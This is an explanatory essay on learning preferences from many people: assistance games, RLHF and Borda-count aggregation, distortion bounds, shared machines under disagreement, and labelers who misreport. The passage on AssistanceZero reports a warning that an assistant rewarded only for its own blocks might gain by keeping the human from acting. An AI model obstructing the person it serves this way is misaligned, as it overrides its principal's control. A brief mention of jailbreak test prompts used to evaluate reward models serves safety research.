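# Learning preferences from many people at once: why theory built for one human and one machine breaks down, and why people may misreport

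## What does the theory assume about one person and one machine?

Preference learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research on how machines can work out what people want from what they do, say or choose. Engineers could instead specify the goal in advance, but they often get it wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that nobody can specify human objectives completely and correctly for machines that act in the real world. He thinks a machine should start out uncertain about those objectives and treat human behaviour as evidence about them.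 Chatbot developers already do something similar on a large scale when they show people pairs of answers and train the model toward the ones people prefer.

Most of the mathematics in this field deals with one human and one machine. Deployed systems serve many people who disagree, and anyone who expects the others to pull the machine away from what she wants may have a reason to exaggerate her preferences. That reason doesn't exist in the one-person theory because of an assumption the theory makes about payoffs. It doesn't have to assume that people are honest by nature.

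### Rewards, policies and equilibrium

A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action, and the number stands for how much a person values it. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what a machine or person does in each situation. Since nobody can list a number for every possible situation, researchers usually describe a situation by a *feature vector*, a short list of measurements. For a car journey the list might hold the travel time, the fuel used and the distance kept from other cars. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

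$$R(s;\theta) = \theta_1\phi_1(s) + \theta_2\phi_2(s) + \dots$$

Here $\phi_1(s), \phi_2(s), \dots$ are features of situation $s$ that anyone can measure, and the weights $\theta$ represent the person's preferences. Learning what she wants then means estimating her weights.

When two or more parties act, the best choice for one may depend on what the others do. A *best response* is a policy that does as well as possible against fixed policies of the others. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing course alone. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain. A *dominant strategy* is at least as good as any other choice whatever the others do, which is a much stricter requirement. Driving on the left is not dominant, because it would be disastrous if everyone else drove on the right. Voting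 for the candidate one prefers is dominant in a majority vote between two candidates. If honesty is dominant, a person can report truthfully without having to guess how others will behave, as they would if honesty were only an equilibrium strategy.

### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy. A program tries actions and shifts toward those that bring more reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, starts with a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour would maximise. To do this, it must assume something about how well she acts. Early versions assumed that she acts optimally. Later ones allow for error and assume that the probability of her picking an action rises exponentially with its value. Even then, many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero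 everywhere fits all behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. Designers therefore add a further rule, or a prior probability, to choose among the candidates.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two flaws in using IRL to build a helpful machine. First, a machine that watches someone make her morning coffee and adopts her reward as its own might try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the machine the objective of maximising *her* reward. The second flaw is harder to fix, because IRL assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as she can, as though nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would also show where the spare beans are and what to do when the pot has stood too long on the hotplate.

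*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, does without demonstrations. In the version of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a person watches two short clips of a machine's behaviour. She marks one as better, marks them as equally good, or says that she cannot compare them, in which case the pair drops out of the data. A person who supplies such judgments is a *labeler*. To turn her choices into a reward function, the method relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two clips, each summed over the steps of the clip, then the probability that she picks $A$ is

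$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

How often she picks each clip depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, she picks each clip half the time. If $A$'s reward is higher by 1, she picks $A$ about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how often the stronger player wins.

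The fitting step, which *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) writes out in full, finds the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. It minimizes a total penalty, the sum of $-\log P$ over all comparisons, where $P$ is the probability that the current estimate gave to the labeler's choice. A choice given a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the penalty and one given 10% adds 2.30, so unlikely choices change the estimate most. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the fitted reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the whole process as a loop in which the new policy produces new clips, the labeler compares them, and the fitting starts again.

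The formula has no term for the labeler's motive. If she deliberately marks the worse clip as better, the fitting step can only treat her answer as an error or as a sign of different tastes. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *AssistanceZero*, where they contrast the assistance game, in which the human is a player, with RLHF, which treats her as a source of feedback outside the problem. The designer therefore has to assume honesty in RLHF. Deriving it would require specifying what the person gains by answering.

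### The assistance game

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a model they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually known as the *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a machine. The machine acts on behalf of the human, its *principal*.

Before play begins, chance draws a starting situation and a hidden parameter $\theta$, which holds everything there is to know about the human's preferences. In the linear case $\theta$ is her list of weights. She observes $\theta$ and the machine does not, though both know the probabilities with which chance drew it. In every round both players observe the current situation, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward,

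$$R(s, a_H, a_M; \theta),$$

where $a_H$ is the human's action and $a_M$ the machine's, and the world moves on to its next situation. Rewards that arrive later may count for less. The machine starts with a prior probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates it as it watches her. Because $\theta$ is the only thing she knows and the machine does not, these updated probabilities, together with the current situation, are all that the machine needs to remember in order to act as well as possible.

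Economists study a similar situation called the principal–agent problem, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee with his own interests. The machine in an assistance game has no interests of its own, so if it does the wrong thing, it does so because it lacks information the human has.

Suppose now that she could announce her parameter $\theta$, and that the machine would take the best action for whatever value she announced, with $a(\theta)$ being the best action for $\theta$. If she tells the truth, she receives $R(a(\theta);\theta)$. If she announces some other value $\theta'$, she receives $R(a(\theta');\theta)$. This cannot be larger, because $a(\theta)$ maximises her reward, so she cannot gain by lying.

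The same reasoning covers the full game, where the human communicates only through her actions. Let $J(\pi_H, \pi_M)$ be the expected total reward when the human follows policy $\pi_H$ and the machine follows $\pi_M$. There is a single $J$ because both players collect the same reward. Take a pair of policies that maximizes $J$. If the human departs from her half of the pair, to mislead the machine or for any other reason, the resulting pair cannot score higher. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses exactly this step in its main proof. The step also works for the machine's half, so the maximizing pair is an equilibrium. The argument requires the human to know what she wants and the machine to pursue the same goal, but it does not require her to have good character.

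### Paperclips and staples

The human's best behavior can differ from what she would do if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example small enough to solve by hand. A human values a paperclip at $t$ and a staple at $1-t$, where $t$ lies between 0 and 1 and only she knows $t$. The machine starts by treating every value of $t$ as equally likely. She acts first, making two paperclips (2,0), one of each (1,1), or two staples (0,2). The machine observes her choice and then makes (90,0), (50,50) or (0,90), and the game ends.

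On her own, she would get $2t$ from two paperclips, $2(1-t)$ from two staples and 1 from one of each. So she would make two paperclips if $t$ is above one half, two staples if it is below, and one of each only if it is exactly one half.

The machine gets no further evidence after her move, so it does best by acting on its average estimate of $t$. If that average is $m$, its options are worth $90m$, 50 and $90(1-m)$, and the mixed batch is best when $m$ is between 4/9 and 5/9. The table shows what follows from each of her choices if the machine assumes she is acting as if she were alone.

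| She makes | Machine's average estimate of $t$ | Machine makes | Total value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 1/4 | (0,90) | $92(1-t)$ |
| (1,1) | 1/2 | (50,50) | 51 |
| (2,0) | 3/4 | (90,0) | $92t$ |

A human who looks ahead compares the totals in the last column. Making one of each beats making two staples when $51 > 92(1-t)$, which means $t > 41/92$, or about 0.446. It beats making two paperclips when $51 > 92t$, which means $t < 51/92$, or about 0.554. So she should make one of each when $t$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. If she were acting alone, she would do so at only one value of $t$.

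The machine can work this out too, but its replies stay the same. After (0,2) it now concludes that $t$ lies between 0 and 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so staples are still the best reply. After (1,1) the average is still one half. Each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

Take $t = 0.49$. She likes staples slightly better, and two of them would bring her 1.02, while the mixed pair brings 1. By giving up that 0.02, she gets a batch from the machine worth 50 to her instead of 90 staples worth 45.9. The mixed pair also leaves the machine better informed. If the machine expects her to act as if alone, it estimates $t$ at 0.5, which is off by 0.01; two staples would have led it to estimate 0.25, which is off by 0.24. If the machine has worked out her policy, it correctly concludes that $t$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. A *misreport*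 is an answer or demonstration that departs from what the person's true preferences would produce, given in order to change the outcome. The mixed pair is not a misreport, even though she likes two staples better, because her true preferences produce it once she counts the machine's hundred items along with her own two.

The machine should make the mixed batch whenever $t$ is above 4/9, or about 0.444, but she begins to ask for it only at 0.446. Between those values, teaching the machine to make the mixed batch would lose her more on her own two items than it would gain on the machine's. Averaged over all values of $t$, looking ahead raises her total in this example only from 69 to about 69.3, because for most values the simple demonstration already leads the machine to the right batch.

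The benefit is clearer in richer tasks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a demonstrator who steers a robot around a grid, and the robot then has to act alone from a random starting square. A demonstrator who acted as if alone went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. One who chose her route to teach visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the teaching routes gave the robot a better estimate of the reward and better results on every measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert demonstration for this reason.

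These demonstrators were simulated, and real ones may find it harder. A survey, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), argues that a person must think about how the robot learns as well as about the task to teach optimally, and that simply demonstrating the task may be easier. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) is more hopeful because people routinely do this with each other: a speaker chooses words with the listener in mind, and the listener interprets them accordingly. Both could be right, depending on how closely the machine's learning resembles a human listener's.

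### Where the one-person theory stands

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy settings, with about twenty possible goals at most. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of the building game Minecraft in which a human has a house in mind and the assistant must help build it without seeing the plan. The number of possible houses exceeds $10^{400}$. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned that most blocks it placed were wrong and ended up building almost nothing. Their system, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. One part of a neural network estimates the finished house from what the human has done so far, another part predicts the human's next moves, and a search procedure uses both to plan.

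With a simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper built about 3%. In a study with real players, people needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this task, so the study does not show that assistance games beat the method chatbot developers use.

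In one experiment, the team replaced the assistant's shared reward with a reward for only its own blocks, to give the standard algorithm a clearer signal. They warned that this was no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

Two theory papers followed in July 2026. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact for $T$ rounds. The human's preference may change between rounds, but not in response to earlier rounds. The assistant can't see her preference, only her actions. The two must develop a common code as they go, using actions that also have to earn reward. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee for this setting. The benchmark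 is a fraction $1-1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. The total shortfall against that benchmark grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. If the two agree on a code before they start, the rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless some computing problems widely believed to be hard have fast randomised solutions.

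So a shared goal removes the motive to mislead but still leaves a hard coordination problem. The guarantee also requires the human to follow an algorithm that no ordinary user follows. She must work out what a planner controlling both her and the machine would do, then carry out her part of the plan.

Lazarski and Fisac look for games in which coordination is easy. In their example, a person and a machine build one of two block shapes, and only the person knows which. At a certain point, the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. If an IRL machine gave her shape a prior probability of $b$, seeing her place a block at the side raises that probability to at most $2b/(1+b)$. If $b$ is below one third, the probability stays below one half, and the machine finishes the wrong shape whatever she does. A machine that expects her to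 teach infers the right shape from the block at the side, because she would have signalled the other shape by putting the block on top. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning yields an optimal equilibrium whenever every goal has an action that signals it alone and the human loses nothing by signalling.

That class is narrow and excludes the paperclip game, which has infinitely many values of $t$, three actions to signal them, and a small loss for signalling near the middle. The authors checked their results by computation on the block example, without human participants.

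All three advances assume a single human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) had already mentioned, as an interesting extension, a machine that serves a group of people whose objectives may compete. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues studied this case in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) and observed that with several humans the game is no longer fully cooperative. The machine maximises some combination of everyone's rewards, such as their sum, while each person maximises her own. A person who departs from the best plan may therefore raise her own reward while lowering the sum. The proof that a person cannot gain by lying relied on both players sharing a single payoff $J$, and there is no such common payoff when several people want different things.

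## What should a machine learn when the people it serves disagree?

Even if everyone is honest, a machine that serves several people has to decide how much each person's wishes count, and people's actions and choices may not give it enough information to carry out that decision.

Fickinger and colleagues call the game with one machine and several humans a *multi-principal assistance game*. Each human $h$ has a reward function $R_h$ that the machine can't see. The designer chooses a *social welfare function* $W$, a rule that turns everyone's rewards into a single number, and the machine tries to maximise

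$$W(R_1, R_2, \dots, R_N).$$

As in the game with one human, the machine is uncertain about the rewards, but the designer has to supply $W$. Fickinger and colleagues mention two common choices. The *utilitarian* rule adds up the rewards, and the *egalitarian* rule counts only the reward of the person who does worst. A couple's machine might have to choose between a holiday worth 9 to one of them and 2 to the other, and a holiday worth 5 to each. The first has the higher sum, 11 to 10, but the second is better for whoever does worst, 5 to 2. Data about the couple can't settle which rule is right. Most of the theory uses the sum or the average, which give the same ranking for a fixed group. Below, "social welfare" refers to the sum or average unless stated otherwise.

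### Why add rewards up?

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that a group's preferences must take the form of a weighted sum, $w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + \dots$, if two assumptions hold. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) states both. The first is that the group's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, so that a coin flip between two outcomes is worth the average of the two. The second, called *Pareto indifference*, is that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is.

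The proof starts from Pareto indifference, which requires two prospects that give each person the same expected reward to rank equally. The group's valuation can therefore depend only on the list of individual expected rewards. If a coin flip decides between two prospects, each person's expected reward is the average of her expected rewards from the two, and the group's valuation is the average of its two valuations. A function of the list that preserves every such average must be a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights could still be negative unless we also require that a change which benefits somebody and hurts nobody counts as an improvement.

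The worst-off rule violates the expected-utility assumption if the designer applies the rule to expected rewards. Say two people want one concert ticket, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to either person leaves the other with 0, so both options score 0. A coin flip gives each person an expected reward of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. Under expected utility, a coin flip can never be better than both of its outcomes. Someone who thinks the flip is fairer than handing the ticket to one of them therefore has a reason to reject Harsanyi's assumption.

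Someone who accepts the theorem still has to find the weights. Multiplying all of one person's rewards by ten doesn't change her choices, since the same option is still best, but it makes her count ten times as much in the sum. Equal weights are therefore meaningless until everyone's rewards are on a common scale, and we can't infer that scale from her choices if she always picks the best option.

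Researchers usually fix the scale of each person's rewards by convention. Fickinger and colleagues assume in their bandit model that each person's rewards over all options add up to 1. Another convention gives each person's favourite option a 1 and their least favourite a 0. The two conventions can select different options from the same preferences. Suppose two people want only the first of three options, while three people like the second and third equally and get nothing from the first. If each person's favourite counts as 1, the second and third options score 3 each and beat the first, which scores 2. If each person's rewards must add up to 1, the three people each give 0.5 to the second and third options, which then score 1.5 each and lose to the first.

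### A compromise that nobody demonstrates

Assume now that the scale is settled and that the designer wants the largest sum. Two people have these rewards for three options:

| Option | First person | Second person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Right | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The middle option is best for the group under either welfare function. But if the machine asks each person to show it what she likes, one always picks left and the other always picks right. Two people with rewards $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ would behave the same way, even though the middle option is worthless to them. The machine can't tell from the demonstrations which pair it is serving, so it can only rely on its prior beliefs about such groups.

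Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version using a *multi-armed bandit*, a repeated choice among fixed options called arms, after the levers on slot machines. Each human knows what every arm is worth to her. In each round the machine either hands control to one human or pulls an arm itself. It sees which arm a human pulls but not what she gets from it. *Regret* is the welfare lost over all $T$ rounds compared with pulling the group's best arm every time. The machine follows an *explore-then-commit* strategy, watching the humans for a while and then settling on one arm.

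With a single human who always picks her best arm, regret is zero, because she loses nothing while the machine watches and the machine then copies her. This is easier than an ordinary bandit problem, where a learner has to try bad arms to find out that they are bad. With several humans who each always pick their own best arm, regret for some groups grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. In the example, the pair loses 0.2 in total reward every round, whether a human or the machine pulls the arm, so watching for longer doesn't help and the loss reaches 200 after 1,000 rounds.

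The result depends on the demonstrators being perfect. Suppose the first person instead picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{5R}$, where $R$ is her reward for it. She then picks left about 71% of the time and the middle about 26%. A machine that knows this formula can use how often she mistakenly picks the middle to infer that the two rewards differ by 0.2, and so how much she minds giving up her favourite. With enough data from both people, it finds the compromise.

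Asking for complete rankings doesn't solve the problem either. The first person ranks left, middle, right and the second ranks them in reverse. They would give the same rankings if the middle option were worth 0.1 to each and their favourites 0.9, but the middle option would then be the worst for the group. The machine also needs to know how strongly people prefer one option to another.

### What pooled comparisons measure

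RLHF usually pools comparisons from many labelers without recording who made which, then fits one reward function as though a single person had made every choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when the labelers disagree, this function ranks options by their *Borda count*.

In an election, the Borda count gives each candidate points according to her place on every ballot. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. A candidate's points from one ballot equal the number of rivals she beats on it, so we can also define the count as the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the second definition because it fits RLHF data directly.

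The connection holds because fitting the reward function to the data makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its recorded number. (This ignores a small penalty that the paper adds so that a best fit always exists.) Under the Bradley-Terry model, if option $A$ has a higher fitted reward than option $B$, the model predicts that $A$ beats any third option more often than $B$ does, and that $A$ beats $B$ more than half the time. So $A$ has more predicted wins in total, and therefore more recorded wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options equally likely to be compared.

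For two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, so a majority that cares little can outvote a minority that cares a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to American universities. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 20, the average user gains 3.2. But 80% of the comparisons favour omitting the information, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

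It would be natural to blame the majority for this. Yet the Borda count can also depart from the sum of rewards when the majority agrees with the sum on every pair, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. Here is a group of five people for whom that happens:

| Option | Each of three people | Each of two people | Total reward | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 2.6 | 7 |
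| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

A majority of three to two prefers A to B, and A has the highest total. B still wins the Borda count because all five people prefer it to C, while only three prefer A to C. Without C, which is nobody's favourite, A would have won. A language model has a vast number of possible answers, so the ranking of two good answers may depend on which bad ones the labelers saw beside them. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, adds that annotation teams often show some kinds of answer, such as longer or more controversial ones, more than others. Each such choice changes the voting rule that training implicitly follows.

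Under mild conditions, the Borda count and the average reward give the same ranking if people's departures from the average reward follow the same distribution for every option, independently of each other. Disagreement does harm when it concentrates on particular options, as it does with the Pell Grant. The paper also helps explain why by showing that an option's Borda count equals its percentile among each person's own rewards, averaged over people. A percentile can't go above 100, so an enormous reward counts for little more than a merely high one. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't regard this as purely a defect, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

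In general, a better algorithm couldn't recover the average from the same comparisons. If each person picks whichever option she prefers, the pooled comparisons don't contain enough information, so every deterministic learning method ranks the average rewards wrongly for some population, even with unlimited data.

The effect also shows up in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts, compared with under 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The team's alternative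 method estimates a spread of rewards for each answer and marks down answers on which the data conflict. One version cut the rate to 13%, with an accuracy on helpfulness of 66% instead of 68%. The conflict was between two sets of instructions, so the experiment is indirect evidence about groups of people who disagree.

### How much welfare can disagreement cost?

RLHF can choose the wrong option, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad that option may be. It uses *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable social welfare to the welfare that a method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 4 means that for some populations people get, on average, a quarter of the welfare they could have had.

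In their model, each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and her choices follow her own Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in reward multiplied by a number $\beta$ that sets how reliably people choose. At $\beta = 5$, someone who values $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0 picks $x$ 99.3% of the time. Everyone shares the same $\beta$, so a person who chooses more consistently must have a larger difference in reward. This makes rewards comparable between people, but it is a strong assumption because a person may also choose consistently out of care or habit.

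Randomness in people's choices helps, as it did with the bandit. If the two people in the compromise example choose in this way with $\beta = 5$, the middle option wins 57% of its comparisons with either alternative, and pooled RLHF picks it. Without randomness, all three options would tie. Older work on voting assumes that people always pick what they prefer. Under that assumption, the Borda count has infinite distortion, and the distortion of even the best randomised rules grows with the number of options. In Gölz and colleagues' setting, distortion doesn't depend on the number of options, provided that the model being trained can move freely to any answer.

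Some loss remains, however. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and there are many options. About 2.5% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. When someone from the small group compares the special option with another, her strong preference raises its chance of winning from 50% to 99%, and it can't go much higher however much she cares. Each person in the large group lowers that chance by only about 1.2 percentage points, but there are 39 times as many of them. The two effects cancel, so every option wins half its comparisons against every other, as if people had chosen by coin flip. Yet the special option has an average reward 2.5 times that of any alternative. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can find the special option except by luck.

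This construction gives a lower bound for every method:

$$\text{distortion} \;\ge\; \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ unless $\beta$ is small. If people give several comparisons each, a method could in principle use the pattern within one person's answers to do better. The bound still applies to any method that rarely picks an option which loses to each of the others head to head, and RLHF is such a method.

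An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the bound exactly. It doesn't fit a reward function. It looks for a random mix of answers that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other mix the model could produce. In particular, it wins at least half against the mix with the highest social welfare. Gölz and colleagues show that the average win rate of $x$ over $y$ is at most

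$$\tfrac12 + \beta\left(\tfrac14\,\bar R(x) - \ell\,\bar R(y)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta},$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward in the population and $\sigma(\beta) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta})$ is the chance that someone picks an option worth 1 to her over one worth 0. If the Nash mix wins at least half against the best mix, the bracket can't be negative. The best mix then has at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the welfare of the Nash mix, and $1/(4\ell)$ is the lower bound above.

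| Method | If the model may change freely | If it must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or without any limit |
| Nash learning | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about $\beta/2$ | about $\beta/2$ |

The same figures hold for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular variant of RLHF that trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward function. The last column matters because developers normally penalise a model for drifting too far from the one they started with. RLHF can then fail badly. Suppose there are three possible answers. Most people love $c$, find $a$ slightly useful and get nothing from $b$, while a tiny minority likes only $b$. Nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, so the fitted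 rewards of $a$ and $b$ depend on how often each of them beats $c$. Because of the minority, $b$ does so slightly more often than $a$ and gets a slightly higher reward. The starting model almost never produces $c$, and the penalty keeps the trained model from learning to produce it. The trained model therefore produces $b$ rather than $a$, although hardly anyone wants $b$.

This can happen only when the answers people compare differ greatly from those the starting model tends to give. When the two match, Gölz and colleagues prove only that RLHF's distortion can reach about $\beta$. A developer who collects comparisons on the model's own outputs therefore avoids this failure. All these bounds are for the worst possible population, so they don't measure how much welfare chatbot users lose in practice. The bounds also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit one Bradley-Terry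 model to votes from people with very different tasks. The top-ranked chatbot may not be the most useful for the average user.

### When people also disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to hold the same beliefs, because its expected rewards all come from a single set of probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, drop this condition and ask which policies are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for someone else.

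In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares about its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ by their own beliefs, so before they see the cake, both prefer this bet to an even split.

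A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry it out. Once the cake is on the table, the robot compares $30r$ for giving it all to Alice, $30(1-r)$ for giving it all to Bob and 20 for splitting it, where $r$ is Alice's weight. None of these values depends on the cake's colour, so the robot always splits the cake if $r$ is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

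Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal machine must let the weights move. At each step, person $j$'s weight is her starting weight multiplied by the probability that her beliefs gave to what the machine has observed so far:

$$w_j \times P_j(\text{observations so far}).$$

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights change to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and she gets the cake. If a second, independent prediction at the same odds also favoured her, the ratio would be 81 to 1. When the machine estimates how well an action serves each person, it also has to use that person's own beliefs, updated on what it has seen. If everyone has the same beliefs, they assign equal probabilities to what the machine sees, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's sum.

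Critch and Russell think such bets could make shared machines more attractive to people, companies or states that would otherwise each build their own. But the gain is odd, because Alice and Bob can't both be right. If red and green are equally likely, each can expect only 15 from the bet, less than the 20 from splitting. The bet yields 30 in total whatever the colour, while splitting yields 40. Anyone who judges by a single set of probabilities and adds up the rewards would tell them to split the cake. Over a long period, a person with mistaken beliefs could lose nearly all influence over a machine she partly owns, even in matters unrelated to her mistakes. She agreed to that in advance, but Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement works only if people still uphold it after they have lost. Their model also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs at the start, and it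 leaves out any control they might exert later.

### One machine for each person

Much of this trouble would disappear if every person had a machine that served only her. Each machine would learn one reward function, so nobody would need to compare her scale with anyone else's or choose a welfare function. The one-person theory would apply unchanged, so she would have nothing to gain by misleading her machine. If people cared only about what they themselves receive, and each machine affected only the person it served, separate machines could also give everyone the best available result.

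A machine that serves only one user still affects other people, and it counts harm to them only as far as she minds it. If she doesn't mind harm to her neighbours, it will take an action that benefits her by 1 unit and harms each of ten neighbours by 5. People also care about what other people's machines do. Stanford's chapter calls these preferences *nosy*. Examples include not wanting others to get instructions for building a bomb or to see a third person's private data. Critch and Russell warn that two nations that can't agree on a policy for a joint system may each build their own, and the race between them leaves less time to make either one safe.

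Adding limits to the loyal machine to protect others still requires someone to set those limits, and people disagree about them too. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that it may be impossible to give everyone even a small private sphere without making them all worse off. In his example, a prude wants nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it herself than let a lewd neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about their own reading, the neighbour reads the book and the prude doesn't, even though both would have preferred that only the prude read it.

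A designer can also protect people from harm within a shared machine. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise the sum of people's rewards, subject to a floor below which nobody's reward may fall. The result is again a weighted sum, with extra weight for the people who would otherwise drop below the floor. If the designer raises the floor as high as possible, the machine follows the worst-off rule. The team applied this to 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, estimating each person's preferences and calculating how well each would fare. Under both RLHF and the plain sum, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. A floor removed those losses but lowered the average somewhat, because of a small number of people whose floors constrained the result. The calculation assumes that a short list of features captures what people want from an answer. It also requires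 a record of who made each comparison, which pooled RLHF discards.

Disagreement about rewards would not harm honesty if everyone wanted the machine to maximise the same welfare function, with the same weights and scales, and cared about nothing else. They would then share a single payoff with each other and with the machine, like the $J$ of the one-person game, and that game's argument for honesty would hold again. They would still have to coordinate, because the first person in the compromise example would have to know about the second to see that she should demonstrate the middle option. Sharing this single goal is a much stronger condition than agreeing that the sum is fair. Someone can accept the sum as a fair rule and still care more about her own reward than about a stranger's, in which case she may gain by misreporting.

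## How can a person gain by misreporting, and who pays for it?

A learning rule is *strategyproof* if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone, so that nobody can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Researchers also use an approximate version of this test. A rule is *ε-strategyproof* if no misreport can raise a person's expected reward by more than ε:

$$\text{reward from honesty} \;\ge\; \text{reward from any misreport} - \varepsilon, \quad \text{whatever the others report.}$$

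The number ε is on the same scale as the rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 means a person can gain little by misreporting, while an ε of 0.5 gives almost no guarantee against it.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies both definitions to RLHF. In the paper's model, the designer fixes the pairs a labeler sees. An honest labeler's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with her true weights, while a strategic labeler's choices follow it with weights she has made up. The paper's model leaves out labelers who flip single answers afterwards, because they might only be correcting a mistake.

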